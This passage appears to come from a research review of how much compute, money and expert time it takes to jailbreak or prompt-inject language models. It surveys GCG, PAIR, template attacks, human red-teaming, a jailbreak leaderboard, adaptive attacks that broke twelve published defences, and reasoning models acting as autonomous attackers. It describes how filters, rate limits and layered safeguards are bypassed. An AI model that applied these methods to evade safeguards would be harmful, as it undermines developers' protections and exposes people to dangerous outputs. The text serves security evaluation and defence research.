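| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 24.5 (0.83) | 44.8 (0.75) | 189.0 (0.67) |

On the final Tulu 3 model, GCG needed about 20 times as much compute as the template attack to reach 50% risk, and PAIR needed almost three times as much. The final model was also easier to jailbreak than the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and the ordinary success rates show this too. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that RLVR rewarded solving problems at the expense of careful refusals, but their experiment doesn't test these explanations.

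Attacks with nearly equal success rates can require different amounts of computing. Templates succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 94% to the largest, but reaching 50% success took 2.8 times as much computing on the largest. With GCG, a gradient search method, it took 20 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected against gradient search than against low-compute templates.

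Some of that contrast comes from how compute is counted. GCG runs the target model 128 times per step, so each step takes more compute on a larger target. By the formulas, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raises the compute per GCG step almost fivefold, even if the larger model is no harder to jailbreak. The compute per template try rises by only about 10%, because most of it goes to the judge, whose size stays the same. After removing these effects, the larger model seems to require about four times as many GCG steps and two and a half times as many template tries. That is a much smaller difference in resistance, though an attacker still needs the full amount of compute.

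Of the two Qwen3 models, SafeRL had additional reinforcement learning against attacks in ordinary language. This training increased the computing that templates and PAIR needed, but it made GCG much more successful. Against SafeRL, templates needed about five times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate for harassment as for cybercrime.

Most of these patterns also appeared on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. Some of those requests come from HarmBench, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than a fully independent set would give.

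Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested whether developing GCG suffixes on one model and using them on Qwen3 8B would save computing. Success reached 0.15 on HarmBench and 0.06 on JailbreakBench, then levelled off despite more steps on the source model. The paper names two different source models, Tulu 3 8B in its description of the method and Qwen2.5 0.5B in its results. The discrepancy matters because, by the formulas, a GCG step takes over five times as much computing on Tulu 3 8B as on Qwen2.5 0.5B.

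They call the transferred attack's success non-trivial but don't report how often Qwen3 8B answers plain requests. The survey *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* reports a separate test in which the same model answered 14% of a different set of requests without an attack, so the transferred suffixes may have added very little. In the earlier test by Chu and colleagues, GCG suffixes developed on Vicuna had an average success rate of 0.34 on other models, below the rate of 0.39 for plain questions.

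### The limit of ten steps

The limit especially handicaps GCG. Ten steps with 128 candidates each make 1,280 evaluations, 0.5% of the original method's 256,000. Each step replaces one token, so the search can replace at most 10 of the 20 exclamation marks it starts from.

GCG's success rates in this test therefore say little about what a full search can do. But they don't make GCG look too expensive, because a full search costs far more. With the same 8-billion-parameter model and 100-token input, the original 500 steps of 512 candidates require about

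$$500\cdot(512+3)\cdot 2(8\times10^9)(100) \approx 412{,}000 \text{ TFLOPs}$$

per request, before any answers or judging. That is over 800 times the reported cost of reaching 50% on the final Tulu 3 model.

This version of PAIR also differs from the original in that it runs one conversation of up to ten prompts instead of 30 short conversations. With fewer fresh starts, it may do worse than the original would with a similar number of queries.

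In the examples that Ehghaghi and colleagues print, the template attack and PAIR both start by sending the plain request, and the software records a successful attack if the model answers. The "cost of a jailbreak" for the untrained Tulu 3 model is therefore probably just the cost of sending that request once.

### Why success rates from different studies don't match

The cost per success depends on what the judge counts as a success. Ehghaghi and colleagues give their judge the attack's current prompt instead of the original request, so it can count an answer as a success even when the prompt has moved to a different subject. In one PAIR run they print, the original request was about downloading pirated files without detection. After several rewrites, the prompt had become a request for instructions on downloading open-source software, and the judge classified the resulting guide as harmful.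 PAIR may therefore cost more per useful answer than the table shows.

*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, an October 2025 survey that Hong, Wu and colleagues have since updated, measures how much this choice can matter. The researchers saved Qwen3 8B's answers to an attack called ABJ, in which a helper model disguises the request, and had the same classifier judge them twice. The classifier labelled 83–94% of the answers harmful when given the disguised prompt, depending on the helper model, but only 3–18% when given the original request. A third method, which judged the answer alone, labelled 27–61% harmful.

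None of these figures is clearly the right one. A judge given the attack prompt may be influenced by its wording, while one given only the original request may miss a harmful answer to a disguised version of it. The survey has no human labels to check the figures against. Chu and colleagues did compare their judge with human labels, on 640 answers. Their three-part labelling by GPT-4 agreed 95% of the time, compared with 76% for searching for set phrases and 67% for a model that gave a single label.

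ABJ's success rate also depended on the helper model. With the judge that saw only the answer, the rate was 27% when Qwen3 8B was its own helper and 61% when the helper was the older Vicuna 13B. Vicuna never refused to help, whereas two OpenAI models refused 12% and 14% of the time. Counting a request as answered if any of the four helpers succeeded would raise the rate to 88%, but would require running all four.

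A low success rate can also mean that the target failed to understand the prompt. Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks on 11 models with 100 requests. Based on a preliminary test without attacks, they chose 50 requests that models answered relatively often and 50 that models answered relatively rarely. They separate the requests that an attack turned from safe to harmful from those that it turned from harmful to safe. For an attack, the change in success rate is

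$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \Pr(\text{safe}\to\text{harmful}) - \Pr(\text{harmful}\to\text{safe}).$$

Ministral 8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55% of the plain requests, but to an average of 25% under the 16 attacks that need only text. The attacks produced new harmful answers for about 9% of the requests and lost existing ones for 39%. Small models sometimes could not decode requests hidden in code or reversed text. The lower rate under attack does not show that Ministral is resistant, because an attacker could have asked plainly.

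The survey also records how many calls each attack made. On hosted models, attacks without a helper model averaged 1.0 call per request and those with one averaged 3.7. The attacks without a helper did better, producing new harmful answers for 27.6% of requests, against 16.1% for those with one. But differences between types of attack were sensitive to which methods were included. Attacks that encode or transform the prompt appeared to have a small advantage on hosted models, which reversed when the researchers left out one method, CodeChameleon.

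These call counts are hard to compare with those in other studies because they may include calls to helpers and judges as well as to the target. The white-box searches averaged 59.3 calls, fewer than the number of candidates GCG scores in a single step, so the count apparently leaves out most of the computation in those searches.

Hong and colleagues conclude that two results are directly comparable only if the model, attack, defence, requests, judge and all their settings match. By that standard, the 0.57 for GCG in the study by Chu and colleagues is not directly comparable with the 0.54 on the final Tulu 3 model. The first comes from 500 steps on five models and the second from ten steps on a single model, with different questions and a different judge.

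### Costs that FLOPs leave out

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a ranking by FLOPs carries over to energy, time and money, apart from a factor that depends on the hardware or contract. They acknowledge that memory limits and how well the work can run in parallel also matter in practice. But the argument covers only computing. A fuller estimate of an attack's cost would be

$$wH + gX + bqA.$$

The first term is the cost of labour, $H$ hours at a wage of $w$. The second is the cost of computing, $X$ operations at a price of $g$ each. FLOPs measure only $X$. The third is the expected cost of losing accounts, where $q$ is the number of queries to a hosted model, $b$ is the chance that a query gets the account closed, and $A$ is the cost of replacing it.

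**Labour** can easily cost more than computing. GCG took Ehghaghi and colleagues between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics chip for 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. At $3.30 an hour, the rate implied by Volkov's retraining costs, each request cost less than 17 cents, which someone paid $50 an hour earns in about 12 seconds. The template attack's eight strategies were free because other people had already invented and published them. If a developer blocks those strategies, the attacker has to find new ones, and the formula for a template try doesn't include that work.

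Access determines which attacks are possible. GCG appears on the shared scale as a more expensive alternative to templates, but an attacker can't run it directly against a hosted model that returns only text. The attacker can instead transfer suffixes from another model, but this worked poorly in this test. The provider runs the hosted model, so the attacker pays the provider's price per token instead of the cost of a graphics chip.

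The expected cost of **account loss** depends on how many suspicious messages an attack sends, which may be unrelated to how much computing it uses. Suppose, for illustration, that each query has a 1% chance of closing the account and a replacement costs $20. Each query then adds an expected 20 cents, possibly far more than its tokens cost, and ten template tries add $2. A search on the attacker's own computer adds nothing to this cost until the attacker sends the finished prompt.

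## Human experts and automated search against defended models, 2025 and 2026

Most of the attacks in the cost comparisons targeted models with no protection beyond their own training. Researchers had meanwhile developed filters, protective instructions and special training, and many reported attack success rates near zero. Those low rates are weak evidence that a defense works if the attacks were weak, and testers disagree about whether programs or people test defenses better.

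A program can run the same attacks on every model, repeat them after each update and report a success rate that others can check. Li, Han and colleagues write in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that human red-teaming (attacking a system in order to test it) also costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. They suspect this is why most defence papers use only automated attacks.

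The argument for using human attackers is that current programs miss too much. Nasr and colleagues contrast language models with image classifiers, where simple algorithms that needed little computation broke defences far more reliably than any person could. Experts still routinely outperform automated attacks on language models, although researchers had expected algorithms to do better there too. In ordinary computer security, attackers also use software tools, but a person usually devises the attack.

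### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In their October 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search driven by a language model, and a public contest with over 500 entrants. For each defence they chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed. The table shows the results of the automated attacks. The evolutionary search targeted Gemini 2.5 Pro unless stated otherwise.

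| How the defence works | Defence | Guards against | Automated attack and success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Injection | Search, 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | Search, 95% |
| | RPO | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning, 98%; gradient search, 96% |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning, 100% |
| | StruQ | Injection | Reinforcement learning, every case tested |
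| | MetaSecAlign (a modified Llama 3.3 70B) | Injection | Search, 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Injection | Search, 90–94% |
| | PIGuard | Injection | Search, 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Injection | Reinforcement learning, over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| | MELON (on Llama 3.3 70B) | Injection | Search, 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

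Of the defences tested, only RPO and Circuit Breakers are designed to stop jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack beat both, but its attacker model had no safety training and received the methods section of the paper describing each defence. It ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each request. Its score included the probability that the target would produce a chosen harmful text, which requires score access. The search against the filters likewise used each filter's confidence score. The results show that the original evaluations were far too weak, but an attacker who sees only text might do worse.

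The success rate also depended on the model being defended. With no added defence, the search succeeded 100% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% on GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of a prompt, barely affected the rate on Gemini but reduced it to 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on instructions add no robustness, but this fits GPT-5 Mini less well than the other three models they tested. They expect several parallel runs would break GPT-5 Mini too.

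They call gradient attacks unreliable and recommend the other three kinds. They point out that gradients are hard to turn into real tokens and that small changes of wording can shift a model's behaviour in large, unpredictable ways. However, they ran gradient search against only one defence, RPO, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning, so their own experiment gives the warning little support. Better evidence comes from the studies by Hofer and colleagues and by Ben-Tov and Sharif, in which random proposals worked about as well as gradients.

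### One algorithm against a crowd

The contest set 40 prompt-injection challenges and offered $20,000 in prizes, or $500 per challenge. Entrants wrote text for an agent to read while it used a tool, then watched its reasoning and actions. They did not know which model they faced or whether a defence was in place. Nasr and colleagues report that the entrants still beat every challenge.

Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the contest and the automated search. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one contestant succeeded in every one.

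But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of one algorithm. The search had up to 800 queries per scenario and no fresh starts, while the number of people trying a scenario was usually somewhat below 500. Pooling that many people's attempts raises the success rate, and more runs would do the same for the search, whose results Nasr and colleagues report varied a lot from run to run. If every run had a 69% chance in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others.

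The comparison with individuals is much closer. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% (about 22), compared with 69% (20) for the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People put more effort into some scenarios than others, so even this is not a controlled test.

Nasr and colleagues also say that the humans collectively needed fewer queries than the automated search. Their wording suggests that they applied each query limit to every person separately. If so, 200 people with a limit of 50 queries each could make 10,000 in total, compared with 800 for the whole automated search.

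In one challenge, the share of successful submissions rounds to 0.0% for both settings of GPT-5. If anyone succeeded, it took more than 2,000 submissions, unless the table uses the contest's stricter scoring rule, which counts an attack only if the agent also completed the user's original task.

Individually, a skilled person and a good search program performed about equally well, which is the relevant comparison for a lone attacker. The collective result matters more to a developer, because anyone can attack a public model and share what worked. But attackers can also run a program many times, so a fair test would give the program many runs too.

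### People in longer conversations

The contest tested injection, where the attacker plants text and waits, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak can talk to the model and adapt to its replies. Li and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, studied this kind of conversational attack using Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, with four defences. Nearly all their red-teamers had tested at least three leading models before release.

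Each red-teamer had at most 30 minutes per request, in a text-only chat window with a choice of three temperatures. If the first person got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch. If a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third person tried. GPT-4o then checked the answers the reviewers had approved. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and GPTFuzzer, on the same 240 requests.

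The table shows success rates in per cent and the published average time people took on successful attempts. The last column estimates the time per jailbreak including failures, assuming each failed request took a full 30-minute session. The estimate is $t + 30(1-s)/s$ minutes, where $t$ is the published time and $s$ is the success rate as a fraction.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | People | Minutes, successes only | Minutes per jailbreak, with failures |
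|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 | 13.9 | 42 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 | 17.3 | 27 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 12.6 | 17 |
| CYGNET | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 16.5 | 29 |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human ones. At $50 an hour, each human jailbreak would cost between about $14 and $35 in labour, far more than the 17 cents of computing per request in the GCG test by Ehghaghi and colleagues. But most of the automated attacks here rarely succeeded, however much was spent on them.

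The study does not isolate the effect of human skill. All six programs sent a single message and used their default settings, while about 92% of the human successes took more than one message. A program that could hold a conversation might have closed part of the gap. Stronger automation did so on one defence, RR, which Nasr and colleagues tested under the name Circuit Breakers. Their reinforcement-learning attack reached a 100% success rate, but it also had score access and a much larger budget than the red-teamers.

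Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, has since compared single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 closed models. Longer conversations succeeded more often against many of the models, but not all. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% on Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4, and by more than 54 percentage points on Gemini 3 Pro. It fell on all three of Amazon's Nova models.

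Li and colleagues also tested a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. The red-teamers lacked expertise in the subject and made little progress in 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted the 30-minute limit and stopped after a total of 240 hours. The red-teamers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined.

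Successful submissions took 20.5 minutes on average, but 240 hours of work produced only 22 answered questions, or almost 11 hours per question. Most of that time evidently went into failed attempts, so an average over successes can understate the expert time needed by a factor of about 30.

### Fixed combinations against current models

The leaderboard that Timm and colleagues published in July 2026, by contrast, uses only attacks fixed in advance, so that every model faces the same test. A program drew 1,000 random combinations of the 67 known building blocks. One experienced red-teamer then specified another 500, choosing additions that tend to work but not tailoring the combinations to any model. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly.

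Timm and colleagues tested the combinations in three stages because running every one on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much. The requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it then worked on at least 54 (75%) of the domain's 72 requests.

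| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert set was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate the expert's advantage. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's combinations were also more likely to work in three or more domains. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted both sets.

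The counts may be too low. An answer counted as a success only if it passed three automated checks, for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. On 600 hand-labelled answers, these checks accepted 2.3% of the failures and rejected 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If they rejected that share of every combination's successes, a combination that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, below the threshold. Many combinations did pass, which suggests that the checks mostly reject borderline answers, but they probably also excluded some good attacks.

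### How the dollar figures arise

The headline cost is the total spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The figures in the table imply that Timm and colleagues spent about $3,700 on random search against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This average has two weaknesses. It counts 20 minor variations on one idea as 20 finds, and it ignores how much testing an attacker needs before relying on a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who takes combinations one at a time, screens each on 8 requests and confirms the promising ones on 103. The expected cost is

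$$\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot R.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt, and $\bar s$ is the share of combinations that pass the screen. $|V|$ is the number of combinations and $w_v$ is the chance that combination $v$ passes both tests, so the fraction is the average number of combinations the attacker must try. $R$ is at least 1 and grows as the successful combinations become more alike.

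Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of the combinations pass the screen, one in 50 passes both tests, and $R$ is 2. Each combination then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the attacker spends about $175. Without the screen, each would take 103 attempts and the attacker would spend $1,030.

This method estimates the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102–$206 for Grok 4.5 and $307–$581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. No universal jailbreak was found for either model in biology. Without the screen, the estimates rise to $719–$954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every version of the calculation ranks the four models in the same order, with the two strongest tied.

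The ranking of domains is less stable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that cyber was Grok's weakest domain and cost $24 to break. In the stricter estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed, at $206. Many of the successful cyber attacks may have been near-duplicates. The announcement also states that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, but in the full report the attack had to work in only one domain.

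For models with no successful combination, the calculation gives a lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations succeeds, the true success rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. Timm and colleagues use the same figure of $14,200 for every model and domain without a success, so it doesn't show which of the two strongest models is harder to break. The figure also applies only to an attacker who draws at random from the same collection.

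All the figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the work of collecting and adapting the building blocks, writing the software and constructing the test requests. Timm and colleagues also do not estimate a cost for the expert's combinations, which would have to include the expert's time. The dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would cost someone starting from nothing.

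### What the expert added

Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates of the random combinations and the expert's for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of the five domains, which gave ten cases. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the ten cases ranked in the same order for both sets. If the expert had found weaknesses of a different kind, some cases that were hard for random search should have been easy for the expert. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise makes attacks more effective on weak points that random search already exposes.

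The expert repeatedly used a small number of effective building blocks, while random search also included many that added nothing or reduced the success rate. A quick preliminary test of each building block might therefore let a program gain much of the expert's advantage.

But the design made any other result unlikely. Both sets drew on the same 67 building blocks, so the expert could not invent a new one. The expert also could not read a refusal and respond to it, unlike the people in the studies by Nasr and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. With only ten cases, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.7. The result measures what an expert adds by choosing among known techniques, which is only part of what experts do.

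The leaderboard also excludes dynamic attacks, which revise their prompts in response to the target. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. They excluded them because each dynamic attack needs its own search against a live model, which would have been prohibitively expensive across so many combinations and requests. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to fixed attacks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

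### What a hosted service adds to the cost

Timm and colleagues attribute the difference between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 to more than a year of work on **layered defences**. Access can't explain it, because attackers have similar text-only access to both models. Besides training a model to refuse, a provider can screen requests, monitor the model's reasoning and internal activations, and screen answers. Anthropic introduced classifiers for such checks with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with ChatGPT Agent that July.

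Timm and colleagues could not see which layer stopped an attack, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reaches a similar conclusion based on work with the models' developers. It finds little relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. In data from a public contest, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

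Each added check increases the number of tries an attack needs. If each check independently stops 80% of attempts, an attacker needs an average of five tries per success against one check and 125 against three. Real checks are less independent, because a disguise that gets past one may get past the others. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded against several filters combined.

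An attacker also learns less from a filter's stock message than from a model's refusal, and the message may not show which layer triggered it. The search by Nasr and colleagues had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial service does not need to reveal.

False alarms limit how strict the filters can be. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks with no filter and 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. It completed 72% with PromptGuard, but the automated search got past that filter 94% of the time.

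**Rate limits** can make automated search very slow. If a service allows 50 messages an hour, a search of 800 queries takes 16 hours, and the 256,000 evaluations of a full GCG run would take about seven months. The same limit barely affects a person, since the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues published average between five and six prompts each (2,912 in total). The researchers did not penalise their red-teamers for extra queries, and they suggest rate limits as a defence for others to study.

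Account bans also hinder attacks more when they need many queries. If each query had a 1% chance of triggering a ban, an attacker would lose about eight accounts in an 800-query search, while someone who sent six messages would have a 94% chance of keeping their account.

These are illustrations, because the studies here did not measure how often real attackers lose their accounts. Nasr and colleagues told the providers about their contest, and Li and colleagues had permission to attack the hosted CYGNET model. Bans and rate limits probably make attacks more expensive than the published figures, and they should raise the cost more for automated search than for a patient person.

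### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It measures a system's resistance by how long its experts need to find one. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, calls this a rough measure.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
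| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row, where the attack time rises about 40-fold from ten minutes to seven hours, is the institute's main evidence that safeguards have improved. But the ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so its time leaves out what someone else spent finding it. The seven-hour attack required a new jailbreak. The rise therefore measures the effect of a developer blocking the known attacks, so that the attacker has to invent one.

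Davies points out that the institute's methods grow more sophisticated as defences improve. If the team now works faster, the seven-hour figure understates how much harder the newer model is to jailbreak. The institute also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, so the figures are too low for most attackers.

The second row shows that progress has been narrow. Developers have concentrated on biological misuse, and a model that takes hours to break in that domain may take minutes in others. This may partly explain why reassuring company reports conflict with the jailbreaks people post online. Timm and colleagues found the same pattern when random search produced universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain except biology.

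In a more recent test, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

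Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 later, in the week of 29 June 2026, and found no universal jailbreak among their 1,500 combinations. OpenAI's updates may account for some of the difference. The more general explanation is that the institute's experts could study the model's responses and build a new attack. Even at $200 an hour, their six hours would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the leaderboard's $14,000 minimum for models where the search found nothing. So that minimum is a poor guide to what a skilled person would need to spend.

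The institute's newest published test of OpenAI's models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), does not update these hours because the institute switched off the cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do.

Developers' bounty programmes also produce human attacks, and supplied just over half of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested. Calculating the hours per jailbreak requires not only the number of successful entries but also the time that all participants spent, including those who found nothing.

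## Models and agents that run the attack, 2025 and 2026

In PAIR and TAP, a language model writes the prompts, but a program written by people controls what the model sees and which prompts are kept. Since 2025, researchers have automated more of the work. In some studies, a model plans and conducts a whole conversation with the target, while in others an agent writes and improves the attack program itself.

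### Conversations conducted by a model

Reasoning models write out their working before they reply, usually where the other party can't see it, so an attacker model can plan several messages ahead. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B as attackers against nine target models. Each attacker tried to get each target to answer 70 harmful requests, with ten turns per request, for a total of 2,520 conversations and 25,200 messages to the targets. The targets saw the earlier turns, unlike in PAIR, where every prompt starts a new conversation.

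Nobody intervened once a conversation had begun, but the researchers had written the attackers' instructions and improved them through extensive pretesting. The instructions covered how to pace the conversation, respond to refusals and persuade the target. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to work without this guidance. The attackers mostly used the kinds of persuasion the instructions suggested. Much of the skill therefore still came from the researchers, though they used one set of instructions for every conversation.

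The headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a request counted as a success if any attacker got a top-scoring reply from any target. Each request thus had 36 conversations in which to succeed. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance, the expected rate would be

$$1-0.9^{36}\approx 98\%.$$

The headline figure is therefore compatible with fairly poor odds in any one conversation.

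The rates for individual models also count only the best result from several conversations per request. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one of the nine targets on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. As a target, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker such a reply on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61%, o4-mini on 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%, or two requests. For each pair of models, Hagendorff and colleagues averaged the highest score in each conversation over the requests. The three stronger attackers often averaged above 4.5 against targets such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, while Qwen3 rarely averaged above 2 against any target.

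The journal version, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), includes a control that used DeepSeek-V3, a model that does not reason before it replies, as the attacker. With the same instructions, only 4 of the 900 replies it drew got the top score, and the researchers conclude that reasoning is essential. One model is weak evidence for that, and Qwen3 235B, which does reason, drew replies with a lower average score (0.55) than DeepSeek-V3 did (0.89).

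In the same study, the researchers tested a defence by adding a fixed safety reminder to every message from DeepSeek-R1. The target then gave a top-scoring reply to only 5 of 900 messages. The researchers did not establish how much the reminder would reduce the target's helpfulness to ordinary users.

### Attacker models that refuse

Attacker models have usually had safety training too, and some refuse to carry out attacks. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew once a jailbreak had succeeded, citing ethical concerns. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target, or confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

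*ATTCK-R* (2026), which introduces an attack that plans long conversations, reports that most of the instruction-tuned models in its tests refused to attack. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused openly, which broke the required output format and stopped the program. At other times it kept to the format but wrote prompts that contained no real attack. The second failure can waste more money, because the program continues a long exchange that cannot succeed. Better instructions made this failure less common, but not rare enough for the full experiment.

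These refusals are a small obstacle for anyone with an open model's weights, since Volkov and Young showed that retraining or editing a model to remove them can cost a few dollars or less. But because of the refusals, an attacker needs either the weights of a second capable model or a hosted model that will carry out the attack, even when the target is a hosted service that returns only text.

### Attacker ability and attack success

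In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied whether stronger models make better attackers. They first retrained 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that refusals would not distort the results. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 requests, with up to 25 tries per request. The attackers used PAIR, TAP, a one-step persuasion method called PAP, and Crescendo, which escalates over a conversation. The researchers kept the best result for each pair.

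An attacking model's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Scores in social-science subjects predicted success better than those in science and engineering, which makes sense for attacks that rely on persuasion.

For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models. If $A$ is the success rate, and $c_a$ and $c_t$ are the test scores of the attacker and target, the fitted curve has the form

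$$\log\frac{A}{1-A} = k\left(\log\frac{c_a}{1-c_a}-\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}\right)+b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each target. Suppose $k=1$ and $b=0$. An attacker then succeeds half the time against a target with the same score. An attacker that scores 62%, about the best in the study, succeeds only 22% of the time against a target that scores 85%.

Panfilov and colleagues represent a human attacker with a score of 89.8% and predict that human red-teaming will become less effective as models improve. This assumes that people's methods don't improve, but the UK AI Security Institute's testers have kept developing theirs. The prediction also relies on a model's general ability to estimate its resistance to attack. Four early Llama models resisted much better than their scores predicted, and the institute found only a weak link between ability and resistance. Panfilov and colleagues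 may have found a closer relationship because their targets varied very widely in ability, from Llama 3.2 1B to o3.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which teams of agents propose prompt injections, compare scores and leave each other notes. Every target, including models that had looked robust on public tests, was less resistant to more capable attacker models, which supports the earlier finding about attackers. The agents only had to trigger a harmless, unrelated action, so the experiment does not measure how well the targets refuse dangerous requests.

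*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models. Training rewarded the attacker for successful attacks and a varied group of defender models for resisting them while finishing their own tasks. It used about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human contestants.

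Wallace and colleagues separately tested an attacker without such training, comparing successive revisions with the same number of independent tries. Revision did better, especially with many queries. Beetham and colleagues had found that revision added little to PAIR, but they used older models, and PAIR allows only three rounds.

### An automated test of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Nicola Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which also develops the attack software. The test used PAIR, TAP, PAP and a set of fixed methods for disguising requests, such as encoding them. The attackers were open models edited to remove their refusals. When an automatic scorer flagged an answer, five judge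 models from different companies reviewed it, and it counted as a successful attack only if at least four rated it harmful.

The judges confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. These totals are not comparable, because Franco ran all four kinds of attack on the first two models but only TAP and PAP on Fable 5.1. An "attempt" in the table is one run of an attack on one request. One TAP run with Franco's settings can send the target about two dozen prompts.

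| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed answers, all attacks | 1,315 | 620 | 1,282 |
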